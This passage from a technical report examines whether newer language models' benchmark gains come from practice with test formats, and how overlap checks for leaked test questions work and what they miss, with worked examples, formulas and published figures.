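The full version adds a term for random noise. The quantity of interest is θ, because two models with equal compute can differ in the equation only through θN. To test whether θ differed from zero, the researchers grouped the models by family, because models from one developer usually share much of their training data and are not independent observations.

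Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and by 19.1 on GSM8K. To prepare all the models equally, the researchers then fine-tuned them on the same task data and retested them. For MMLU, they used three passes through the auxiliary split. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public datasets, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. Compute also predicted the scores better, with the equation explaining 94% of the variation on MMLU before the shared fine-tuning and 99% after it.

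These results compare models at equal pretraining compute. A newer model pretrained with more compute still scored higher than older ones after the shared fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B also roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to pretrain but has almost nine times as many parameters and costs much more to run.

### Three supporting experiments

If practice explains the lead of newer models, then giving older models practice should reproduce it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that one pass through the auxiliary split raised older models' MMLU scores by 8.6 points, and training on the mathematics problems raised their GSM8K scores by 22.3 points. Both gains slightly exceed the newer models' lead, which makes sense if only some of the newer models had such practice. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the original older models and the practised copies on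 the same data, the difference between the two groups fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The other two experiments changed the scoring method. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, under which newer models had no clear lead over older ones. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's lettered format, newer models led by more than 11 points on each. When they scored MMLU by the cloze method, the lead on MMLU nearly disappeared. The table gives the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

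| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Multiple-choice scoring | Multiple choice, after fine-tuning all models on the auxiliary split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. The HellaSwag result is especially informative because the auxiliary split contains training questions from ARC but none from HellaSwag. Training on school exam questions closed the gap on a test about how everyday scenes continue, and the exams and the test share the lettered format.

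Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models probably lead on MMLU because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they have memorised test questions or know more. The case against memorisation is good but incomplete. A model that had memorised the text of the right answers should also do better under cloze scoring, and newer models did not. But copies of MMLU usually give the answer as a letter, and a model that had memorised "B" for a question would gain under multiple choice but perhaps not under cloze. Memorised letters are a less likely explanation for the HellaSwag results, because the researchers had to rewrite that benchmark to add letters.

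The conclusion about knowledge depends on how well cloze scoring detects differences in knowledge, and it detects them poorly in strong models. On ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues measured 93.7% for Llama 3 70B under multiple choice and 69.0% under cloze. If cloze scores bunch together in this way, a real difference of several points could shrink to one or two. The cloze result on MMLU would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing together with the shared fine-tuning, which removed the same gap while keeping the lettered format.

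None of the experiments separates format from ability on GSM8K. Its questions have no options, so cloze and multiple-choice scoring can't be compared. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well make a model better at mathematics. The two groups of models ended up level after the same fine-tuning, but we can't tell how much of the older models' gain came from skill and how much from familiarity with the kind of answer the test requires.

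### What happens to rankings

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving all 56 models the same preparation changed their ranking. On MMLU, the average model moved 4.8 places and the largest move was 16. On GSM8K, the average was 7.7 places and the largest was 21.

Fine-tuning also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better for its compute than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU. From those scores, one could reasonably have concluded that making Pythia larger was pointless. After fine-tuning, the three families lay on nearly the same line when score was plotted against compute. Differences in training data may explain the earlier gaps, since Qwen 1.5's pretraining mixture included instruction data, while Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection of texts that probably contains little resembling a test.

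The researchers also measured how far models released after November 2023 had raised the best score available for each amount of compute. The improvement was about a sixth as large once every model had received the same preparation, so much of the apparent progress in efficiency during those months came from preparing for the tests.

### The scale at which ability appears

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than chance, and scores begin to climb only above a certain scale. Researchers call this emergence, and it worries people who want to predict what the next model can do. In the equation above, c is the point where scores begin to climb.

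For the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated this point repeatedly as they fine-tuned on more of the auxiliary split.

| Practice questions | Compute at which MMLU scores rise above chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² operations |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The threshold fell to about one-twentieth of its original value, and the sudden jump largely disappeared. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after. This would be expected if the smaller models already had some of the knowledge but could not express it as a letter.

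Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU remained when they used the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives each option, instead of accuracy. They were testing a well-known alternative explanation for emergence, that accuracy gives no credit for a near miss and so can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The jump was much less pronounced under cloze scoring, which again points to the lettered format.

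*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* supports the general pattern with a different method. The researchers tested copies of three OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during pretraining. They ordered these copies by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, instead of by compute. On both MMLU and GSM8K, scores began to rise in weaker models after fine-tuning, and in still weaker ones with more fine-tuning data. Models of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike.

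That study is better evidence for the shift than for its cause, because its models were fine-tuned on questions from MMLU itself and could have learned some of the subject matter along with the format. Fine-tuning also slightly raised the scores of models that were still below the point where scores start to climb. The researchers attribute most of this small rise to trivial features of the fine-tuning data.

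### How strong is the causal claim?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues claim that newer models outperform older ones at equal compute mainly because they had more training on the test task. Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so the researchers could not observe that training. They used release date as a proxy, but many other things also changed around the end of 2023.

The results were similar when the researchers moved the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024. They also divided the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English, and the shared fine-tuning removed these gaps as well. Chinese text is unlikely to improve a model's performance on English exams. More plausibly, the developers who used it also tended to include more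 material resembling the tests, so language, like date, would be a proxy for how much of that material a model had seen.

An appendix to the paper states the assumptions behind the causal claim. A model's date may affect its compute, its amount of task training and, in other ways, its accuracy. Compute may also affect task training. Fine-tuning every model on the same data is meant to give them all the same amount of task training. If it does, the part of the newer models' lead that disappears is the effect of task training, and any lead that remains comes from something else. By this method, task training accounted for 7.1 points of the lead on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2).

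The estimated effect of other improvements was close to zero on both benchmarks, but the MMLU estimate is more precise. On MMLU it was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, which gives a 95% interval from about −2.2 to 1.4, so other improvements could explain at most a small part of the 7-point lead. On GSM8K it was 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, which gives an interval from about −6 to 6, so other improvements might explain up to a third of the 19-point lead.

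This reasoning needs two assumptions that are hard to check:

1. The benefit of task training must level off, and the shared fine-tuning must be long enough to reach that level. Otherwise, models that had practised during pretraining would still be ahead. The researchers point out that the older models did catch up. That is some evidence, but it is also the result that the assumption is supposed to help explain.
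2. Fine-tuning after pretraining must have much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and MMLU score. It was right 64.6% of the time. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, it was right 52.2% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. But two groups of models can have the same scores for different reasons.

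*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) offers more direct but mixed evidence from models pretrained on data chosen to match ten benchmarks. With one collection of web text, these models reached the same average score as models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset, using only 55% of the compute. They did better than every alternative on all the benchmarks except MMLU. Text that resembles a benchmark can also contain the facts that the benchmark tests, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of format either. It does confirm that developers can gain a lot by matching pretraining data to tests.

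The strongest evidence that this explanation is incomplete comes from harder benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their comparison on five of them, using the models they had already fine-tuned. Newer models led on all five before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the lead vanished on GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell by 40% and was no longer significant. But the lead remained significant on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it fell by only 19%, and on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, where it fell by 33%.

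The researchers suspect that their practice data did not fit these two tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, whereas the auxiliary split mostly has four, so the models had no practice with the letters E to J. When the researchers cut each MMLU-Pro question to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This supports their suspicion, but the 1.6 points may still mean that newer models know a little more for their compute. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* adds a reason for caution by showing that, on reasoning tasks, the same base model can end up with substantially different scores depending on the dataset used to prepare it.

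The claim is well supported for MMLU, where changing the format, changing the scoring and adding practice all led to the same conclusion. For GSM8K and the hardest benchmarks, task training plausibly explains most of the lead, but the evidence doesn't rule out real improvement.

### Is the gain spurious?

The mechanism described above partly supports both Zhou and colleagues, who called some of their gains "spurious", and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who take a more tolerant view. The gain is spurious as a sign of new knowledge, but the score before the training was misleading too, because a model that knows many of the answers and always says A gets only 25%.

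Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers left altitude training open to everyone, and it became a normal way to prepare. The comparison is a good argument for equal preparation but a weaker defence of the skill itself, since altitude training makes a runner fitter, whereas few people who use a language model need it to answer with a single letter.

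## How do overlap checks look for test questions in fine-tuning data?

Besides teaching the format, MMLU's auxiliary split could raise scores more simply by containing some of the test questions. An overlap check searches training data for text that matches test questions, and developers call removing the flagged text decontamination. The simplest checks are quick but raise many false alarms, while more careful ones need a second language model to judge each possible match. For the auxiliary split, arithmetic settles much of the question without a check. The split would have to contain about 15% of the MMLU test to explain LLaMA-2's gain of almost nine points.

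### Deduplication is a different job

Decontamination compares training documents with test questions. It is easy to confuse with deduplication, which compares training documents with each other and removes surplus copies. Deduplication can't replace decontamination because it keeps one copy of everything. If 40 web pages reproduce a test question, deduplication may delete 39 of them, and the model can still learn the question from the remaining page.

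In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on choosing medical text for further pretraining, the researchers first dropped every document that shared a run of 13 words or tokens with a test item, then separately removed near-duplicates among the remaining documents. They had good reason to look for test items because one of their benchmarks, PubMedQA, takes each question from the title of a medical article and its context from the abstract, and their training data came from the same literature.

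### The steps of a check

Most checks work with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. "How many chromosomes does each" is a 5-gram. A typical check has six steps:

1. Normalise the text. A program converts everything to lower case and strips punctuation and prompt wording such as "Answer:", so that trivial differences in layout don't hide a match.
2. Choose what to match: the question alone, or the question with its options, its answer or the passage it refers to.
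3. Build an index. The program lists every n-gram in the test questions and notes which question each one came from.
4. Compare. The program runs through the training data, looks up its n-grams in the index and computes an overlap score for each pair of texts that share any.
5. Apply a threshold, above which a pair counts as a match.
6. Remove the matching text, the whole training example or the whole dataset.

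Pairing every MMLU test question with every auxiliary question would make 1.4 billion pairs. The index lets the check skip nearly all of them because they share no long n-gram.

The second step depends on what one is worried about. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows two MMLU questions found on web pages. One page contained the question and its answer almost word for word, so it could teach a model the answer. The other had the question but neither the options nor the right answer, so it could only make the question familiar.

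Anyone running an overlap check also has to decide which of the benchmark's splits to protect. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, removed matches with any split, because its developers sometimes tested the model on a benchmark's training questions to get a larger sample. Applied literally to MMLU's auxiliary split, that rule could flag every question as a match with itself. A check for leaked test questions has to compare the auxiliary split with the test split only.

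Developers also differ in how much they remove. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which follows GPT-3's, cuts out the matching text and keeps the rest of the document, unless the cuts split it more than ten times. Others drop the whole example. The developers of Tülu 3, an open set of fine-tuning data and methods, exclude an entire training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation questions, according to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*. Their software can also remove individual matches, which it finds by comparing full text, n-grams or meaning.

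### Containment and Jaccard similarity

Let Q be the set of n-grams in a test question and D the set in a training document. Two measures of overlap are common:

containment = (number of n-grams in both Q and D) ÷ (number in Q)

Jaccard similarity = (number of n-grams in both Q and D) ÷ (number in Q or D or both)

Containment is the share of the question's n-grams that appear in the document. Jaccard similarity is the share of all n-grams in either text that appear in both, so it is high only when the texts are of similar length. For example, if a 1,012-word web page includes an exact copy of a 20-word question, the question has eight 13-grams and the page has 1,000 (if none repeats). Containment is 8 ÷ 8, or 100%, but Jaccard similarity is 8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8%, so a check that relied on Jaccard similarity between whole documents would miss the copy.

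A check can also measure containment the other way, as the share of a training document's n-grams that appear in the test data. *Infini-gram* (2024), a study of very large n-gram models, discarded a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams appeared in the test data. Under that rule, the web page above would score 0.8% and stay. The rule suited the study because its purpose was to find copies of the held-out documents used for testing, but it would be a poor way to find exam questions inside long pages.

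Computing Jaccard similarity for every pair of documents in a large collection would take far too long, so developers estimate it with a method called MinHash:

1. A hash function assigns each n-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for the same n-gram.
2. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest of these numbers.
3. Every n-gram in the two documents combined has the same chance of having the smallest number. The documents' smallest numbers agree only if that n-gram is in both, so the probability that they agree equals the Jaccard similarity.
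4. The program repeats this with many hash functions. The share of them on which two documents agree is an estimate of their similarity.

To avoid comparing every pair, the program sorts the numbers into groups and looks only at documents that agree on an entire group. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building pretraining datasets, used 14 groups of nine in one analysis. Two documents with Jaccard similarity J agree on all nine numbers in a group with probability J⁹, so the chance that they agree on at least one group is

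1 − (1 − J⁹)¹⁴

This is about 87% for J = 0.8 and 3% for J = 0.5. MinHash is therefore good at finding near-copies of similar length, as deduplication requires, but containment is better for finding a short question in a long text.

### What one changed word does

A text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams. This invented question has 20 words, so it has 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 runs of 13 words, or 13-grams: "How many chromosomes does each human somatic cell contain before it begins to divide by mitosis into two daughter cells?" The first covers words 1 to 13 and the last covers words 8 to 20, so all eight include the tenth word, "before". If a training example uses "when" instead, the answer is still 46, but the two questions no longer share any 13-grams. Shorter n-grams are more likely to still match after a change like this.

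| Length of n-gram | Number in the question | Broken by changing word 10 | Surviving | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 words | 13 | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| 5 words | 16 | 5 | 11 | 69% |

The position of the change also matters, because changing the first word would break only one of the 13-grams and leave seven. A question with fewer than 13 words has no 13-gram, so a 13-gram check can find it only if the text it compares includes the answer options.

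A less strict check would also miss the altered question. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for fine-tuning an open model, took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each test item and dropped a training example if it contained at least half of them. If the phrases came from the question alone, the altered version would contain 38% of them and stay in the data. Its Jaccard similarity to the original, using 5-grams, is 11 ÷ 21, or 52%, well below the 80% threshold the medical researchers used to remove near-duplicates.

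Short n-grams catch more altered questions but also match more innocent text. One remedy is to give rare n-grams more weight. Thousands of exam questions contain "which of the following is", so a match on it is weak evidence, but few texts contain "each human somatic cell contain". *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, weights n-grams in this way and requires short items to match more closely than long ones. It also lengthens the n-grams for questions from five tokens to eight. It reports a scan of all the models' training data against 208 benchmarks, which found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, but notes that the method can't find paraphrases or translations.

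### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The two chromosome questions would score close to 1, and so should a version that shares hardly any words with the original.

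It is hard to choose a similarity threshold for embedding search. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an MMLU example in which embedding search could not easily distinguish a reworded history question from other questions on the same subject. A low threshold flags many unrelated history questions, and a high one misses reworded copies. The researchers therefore used embeddings only to shortlist the training examples most similar to each test question. They then asked a strong language model, such as GPT-4, whether each example was a rephrased version of the question.

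Using a language model to judge every pair would be slow and expensive, so it judges only a shortlist from the embedding search. The check therefore misses any matching pair that the search ranks too low to make the shortlist.

### False matches

Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to false matches because unrelated questions can have the same options. Yang, Chiang and colleagues give two MMLU questions about abstract algebra as an example. The questions present different pairs of statements about groups, but both list the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", in that order. The options and their letters (A to D) make a run of 12 words. If the check also keeps the word "Answer:", which follows the options in MMLU's prompt, the two questions share a 13-gram.

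Matching the question without its options avoids this, but it makes short questions harder to find. It also doesn't help with questions about a passage. Each RACE passage has several questions, and they look nearly identical to a check that includes the passage with each one. And because a short question adds so little text to a long passage, checking the whole item reveals little about whether the question itself has leaked. In *Olmo 3*, an early version of the check mishandled DROP, a benchmark of short questions about passages. To separate these parts, *K2-Horizon* splits each item into a question, an answer and an optional passage.

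Stock phrases cause false matches in any kind of text. The GPT-3-style check in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ignores n-grams that occur more than 10,000 times in the pretraining data.

False matches can make up most of what a check removes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open multilingual model, lists how many examples its check removed from each fine-tuning dataset. The check removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17%) from one multilingual dataset and 47 of 219,223 from another. The developers say that most of the 60,367 were false positives, so a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a dataset contained many test questions.

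Removing too much text can also lower a model's score. In its deduplication experiments, *DataComp-LM* compared different minimum lengths for the n-grams that count as repeats. The resulting model scored 32.5% on MMLU with a minimum of five tokens and 44.3% with a minimum of 13. The two runs also divided the data differently, so length may not explain the whole gap. But the researchers point out that a low minimum deletes ordinary lines such as "1 stick of butter" from recipes, and there is no reason to expect a decontamination check to delete fewer of them.

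### Checks in use

Early overlap checks used simple rules. According to Yang, Chiang and colleagues, GPT-3's developers counted a shared 13-gram as contamination, while GPT-4's developers counted a shared run of 50 characters, or about eight English words. Many developers still use GPT-3's rule. Two reports from 2026 describe more elaborate methods.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe a small model for robots and cars. To check its pretraining data, they compute a score for each pair of a test question and a training document:

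score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

Both overlaps give more weight to rare text, and the question overlap uses 5-grams. The team counts a pair as contaminated if the score is at least 0.8 or the answer overlap is at least 0.5, and settles borderline cases with rules for each benchmark and by hand. Because of the weights in the score, a document that contains the whole question word for word but not its answer scores 0.75, just below the threshold, so whether it counts depends on the rules for borderline cases.

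The same team searches fine-tuning data by meaning. It retrieves examples with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a test question, then has a language model judge them and people check the results. A pair counts as overlap only if both texts mean the same and test the same thing.

The *IronLLM* team then removed the matched questions from each test and scored the model again, without retraining it. If the model had benefited from seeing those questions, its score should fall. It rose by 1.0 point on MMLU-Pro and by 0.6 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, and fell by 1.7 on GSM8K. This is some evidence, though not strong, that leaks did not inflate the two MMLU scores. The matched questions may have been harder or easier than the rest, in which case removing them would change the score even if the model had learned nothing from them.

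NVIDIA's check for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) relies more on a language model's judgement. It covers the data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The check first reduces each training example to its problem statement and strips wording that recurs throughout the dataset. It then compares the example with every test question by shared 8-grams and 13-grams and by the embeddings of short overlapping chunks. A pair goes to the language model if it ranks among the closest matches for its test question and has either a containment of at least 0.5 or a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

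The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gives each pair one of six labels:

- Direct copy: the example reproduces the test question with at most minor edits.
- Paraphrase: it poses the same specific problem in other words.
- Answer leakage: solving it also yields the answer to the test question.
- Method leakage: the same method solves both, and only the numbers or surface details differ.
- Style overlap: the two share only a topic or format.
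- No contamination.

The judge also grades severity from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed). NVIDIA removes an example if it has one of the first four labels and a severity of at least 3. The check therefore removes more than copies, but not everything on the same topic. The story about Alice's postage would count at most as style overlap with an MMLU question. In a test on artificial data, the judge wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions but missed some heavily altered copies.

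NVIDIA checked its training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total. The removed examples matched 1,808 test questions, of which 1,254 came from MMLU-Pro. That benchmark has 12,032 questions, so about 10% of them had a serious match in the training data.

### Counting examples and counting questions

NVIDIA's figures of 0.09% and 10% are both correct, but the first is a share of training examples and the second is a share of test questions. Only the second can be used to estimate how far a score might be inflated.

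*FLUX* (2026), a report on a pretraining dataset, found that 117 of the roughly 62 million documents searched, or two in every million, matched MMLU questions. These documents matched 322 questions in total, presumably because some pages reproduced several questions from the same practice exam. If all 322 belong to the test split, they make up 2.3% of it.

In a November 2026 audit in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, researchers searched 6,072,160 examples from 309 fine-tuning tasks for questions from six benchmarks. They first looked for exact copies, after removing punctuation and prompt wording, and then for shared 13-grams.

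| Benchmark | Test questions | With an exact copy | Sharing a 13-gram | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0 | 112 | 0.9% |
| BBH | 5,761 | 0 | 30 | 0.5% |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 1,324 | 0 | 275 | 20.8% |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| MuSR | 756 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 0 | 5 | 0.9% |

The table counts matching test questions, not training examples, since each percentage is the number of matches divided by the number of test questions (112 ÷ 12,032 = 0.93% for MMLU-Pro). It doesn't show how many of the six million training examples match those 112 questions.

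The researchers call the 13-gram matches candidates, because a shared 13-gram can come from a repeated template or a common mathematical expression. That probably explains many of the 275 matches for MATH, but someone would have to read them to be sure. The researchers also searched by meaning, but the paper gives no results for that search. The zeros in the table rule out exact copies but not paraphrases.

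NVIDIA found serious matches for 10% of MMLU-Pro, and this audit found possible matches for 0.9%. The two teams searched different data, and NVIDIA's judge also counts paraphrases and problems that need the same method, so the gap doesn't show that either check was wrong.

### Checking the auxiliary split

None of these checks gives a count for MMLU's auxiliary split. The November 2026 audit comes closest. Its 309 tasks include versions of RACE and ARC, two of the split's sources, and MMLU-Pro reuses many of MMLU's questions. The audit's low count suggests that those two sources contain few word-for-word copies of test questions, but it doesn't cover the law file.

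Someone checking the split could follow the six steps above with a few adjustments. The first is to download the auxiliary questions only once, since the original version repeats them under every subject. RACE passages should be checked separately from their questions, because long stories contain many n-grams and would produce most of the chance matches. The science questions from ARC and OpenBookQA are often too short for 13-grams, so they need shorter n-grams, with more weight on rare phrases. A search by meaning would also help, because simple questions, such as which gas plants absorb, are likely to recur in slightly different words.

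Real matches are most likely in the law file, because the pool of bar exam questions that Hendrycks and colleagues described is so small. The file may hold the 2,000 or so questions from their RoBERTa experiment, and MMLU's Professional Law subject has another 1,534 in its test split. If both sets had been drawn independently at random from a pool of 5,000, about 40% of the test questions would also be in the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues presumably kept the two sets apart, so whole copies should be much rarer. But writers of practice exams borrow from each other, and two files from such a small pool could easily contain the same case in slightly different words. A person or a language model would have to read the matches, because two questions can share a long scenario and still ask about different points of law.

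### How much could leaked questions explain?

Suppose that a share f of the test questions leaked into the training data, and that the model answered a share a of them correctly before training. At best, it now answers all of the leaked questions correctly. It already had a of them right, so leakage can raise its score by at most

gain ≤ f × (1 − a)

Rearranging this formula gives the smallest share of leaked test questions, f, that could explain a given gain from a starting accuracy a: f ≥ gain ÷ (1 − a). In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA-2 rose from 42.95% to 51.61%. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, f is at least 8.66 ÷ 57.05, or 15%, which is about 2,100 test questions.

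The other models in that experiment make a leak an even less likely explanation. All four trained on the same split, so the share of leaked questions must be the same for all of them. To explain OpenLLaMA's rise from 26.49% to 43.12%, 23% of the test questions, or almost 3,200, would have to have leaked. RACE's English stories are unlikely to contain MMLU questions, so more than a quarter of the 12,000 or so auxiliary questions from other sources would have to be copied from the test.

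Those figures assume the model memorizes leaked questions perfectly. If it memorized as little as GPT-Neo did after training on the test questions, many more questions would have to leak to produce the same gain.

Leaked test questions in the law file can't account for all of LLaMA-2's 8.7-point gain. Professional Law makes up 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions, or 10.9%. If all of them had leaked, and LLaMA-2 had previously been guessing at law with 25% accuracy, its overall score could have risen by at most 0.109 × 75, or 8.2 points. Leaked law questions might still account for a point or two, so that file is worth checking.

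The same formula can be applied to the rules and counts above. Tülu 3's limit of 2%, applied to MMLU alone, would allow up to 280 test questions, which would add at most 1.1 points to the score of a model that starts at 43%. The 322 questions found by *FLUX* would add at most 1.3 points to the same model's score. A leak of 10%, like the one NVIDIA found for MMLU-Pro before it cleaned its data, could add about 5 points to the score of a model that starts at 50%, which is enough to change a ranking.

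### Removing the matches and training again

The most direct way to measure how much matches affect a model's score is to remove them and train the model again. *DataComp-LM* did this for its pretraining data. The researchers flagged every web page that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its options, then deleted the matching text. They searched only for the last sentence because some questions include long passages, and a search for the full text could miss copies with a different layout. They found many false positives in the results, so they had deleted more text than necessary.

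They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the cleaned data. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, against 51.8% for the same kind of model trained on the original data. They did the same for HellaSwag, and the score rose from 77.9% to 78.4%. Removing real leaks should lower a score, so the deleted matches were probably not raising the scores. The small rises are most likely noise from the choice of questions and differences between training runs.

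*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports a similar test with a slightly different result. The researchers removed 13-gram matches with English benchmarks from their own selection of web text and from the standard dataset they compared it with, and performance fell slightly for both. Their selection still did better than the standard dataset, even when they removed matches only from their own data. The matches may therefore have helped both models a little, but they don't explain the difference between them.

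Both experiments concern pretraining, in which a test question is a few words among billions. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often repeats it, so a leaked question probably has more effect there. An equivalent experiment for MMLU would take little compute. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the original auxiliary split and another on the split with every match removed, then compare their scores. Fine-tuning a third copy without the law file would show whether those questions matter. If the gains come mainly from practice with the format, all three copies should improve by almost the same amount.

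## What do overlap checks miss?

Overlap checks often miss reworded or translated test questions, and problems that look different but have the same solution. Better matching finds many of these, but no form of matching can detect a gain from practice with a benchmark's format or conventions, because that gain doesn't depend on any training example resembling a particular test question.

### Rewording on purpose

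In a 2023 study, Yang and colleagues tried to get reworded test questions past the usual overlap checks. They had a language model such as GPT-4 reword each question, ran an overlap check on the result, and asked for another version whenever the check found a match. In a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, for example, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day", while the plot and numbers stayed the same.

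They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on reworded MMLU and GSM8K questions, and CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, on reworded HumanEval problems. The table shows percentage scores on the original tests.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
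| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, the leading model at the time, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Yang and colleagues describe their small models as on par with it on all three benchmarks. The MMLU scores in the table come from training on questions with reworded options. When the options kept their original wording, the two models reached 88.5% and 89.9%. Even training on a Chinese translation of both questions and options raised the English test scores to 74.3% and 80.9%.

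To compare ways of detecting such rewording, the researchers took questions from three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, sociology and US history) and built 100 pairs of a question with its reworded version and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by its F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real matches, and recall is the share of real matches that the method flags. Both are 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that finds no real matches. The ranges below cover the three subjects.

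| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Embedding search with a multilingual model | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Embedding shortlist judged by a language model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The last method, which Yang and colleagues proposed, raised no false alarms in this test. Its precision was therefore 1, which makes its recall F1 ÷ (2 − F1), or between 89% and 98%.

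The zeros for the 10-gram check are not very surprising, because the researchers kept rewording each question until a check of this kind no longer found it. Their result shows that someone determined to cheat could evade the check, but it doesn't show how often the check would miss a question that someone had reworded on a website without trying to evade it.

### Rewording by accident

Yang and colleagues also ran their method on public training data and found that 79 of the 5,000 test questions (1.6%) in the mathematics benchmark MATH had a reworded version in the benchmark's own training split. In one test question, the task is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11. In the training version, it is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. A developer who used only the official training split would still have trained on reworded test questions.

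Data written by language models can contain duplicates of benchmark problems that nobody copied on purpose. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, had matches for 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%).

The method found much less overlap with MMLU. In one part of the Flan collection, it found matches for 76 of the 14,042 test questions, including one about which meat goes into a Reuben sandwich. By the leakage formula in the previous section, 76 questions could add at most 0.3 points to the score of a model that starts at 43%. The search considered only the closest training example for each question, so it may have missed some matches, but it would have to miss a great many to change the score much.

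Some pairs of training and test problems are hard to classify. In a GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's ages now, which is 50. A training problem tells the same story about Diane, who is 16, but the relations hold when she turns 30 and the answer is 47. Memorising "47" would not help a model solve Emil's problem, but learning the steps would. Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on such pairs only memorise solutions, and leave open whether the pairs count as contamination. If learning to solve Diane's problem is enough to solve Emil's, Diane's problem is a semantic duplicate under the definition Spiesberger and colleagues use.

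### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of text for semantic duplicates. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data, and took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later stages. They looked for duplicates of four benchmarks:

- MBPP, the short programming problems mentioned earlier.
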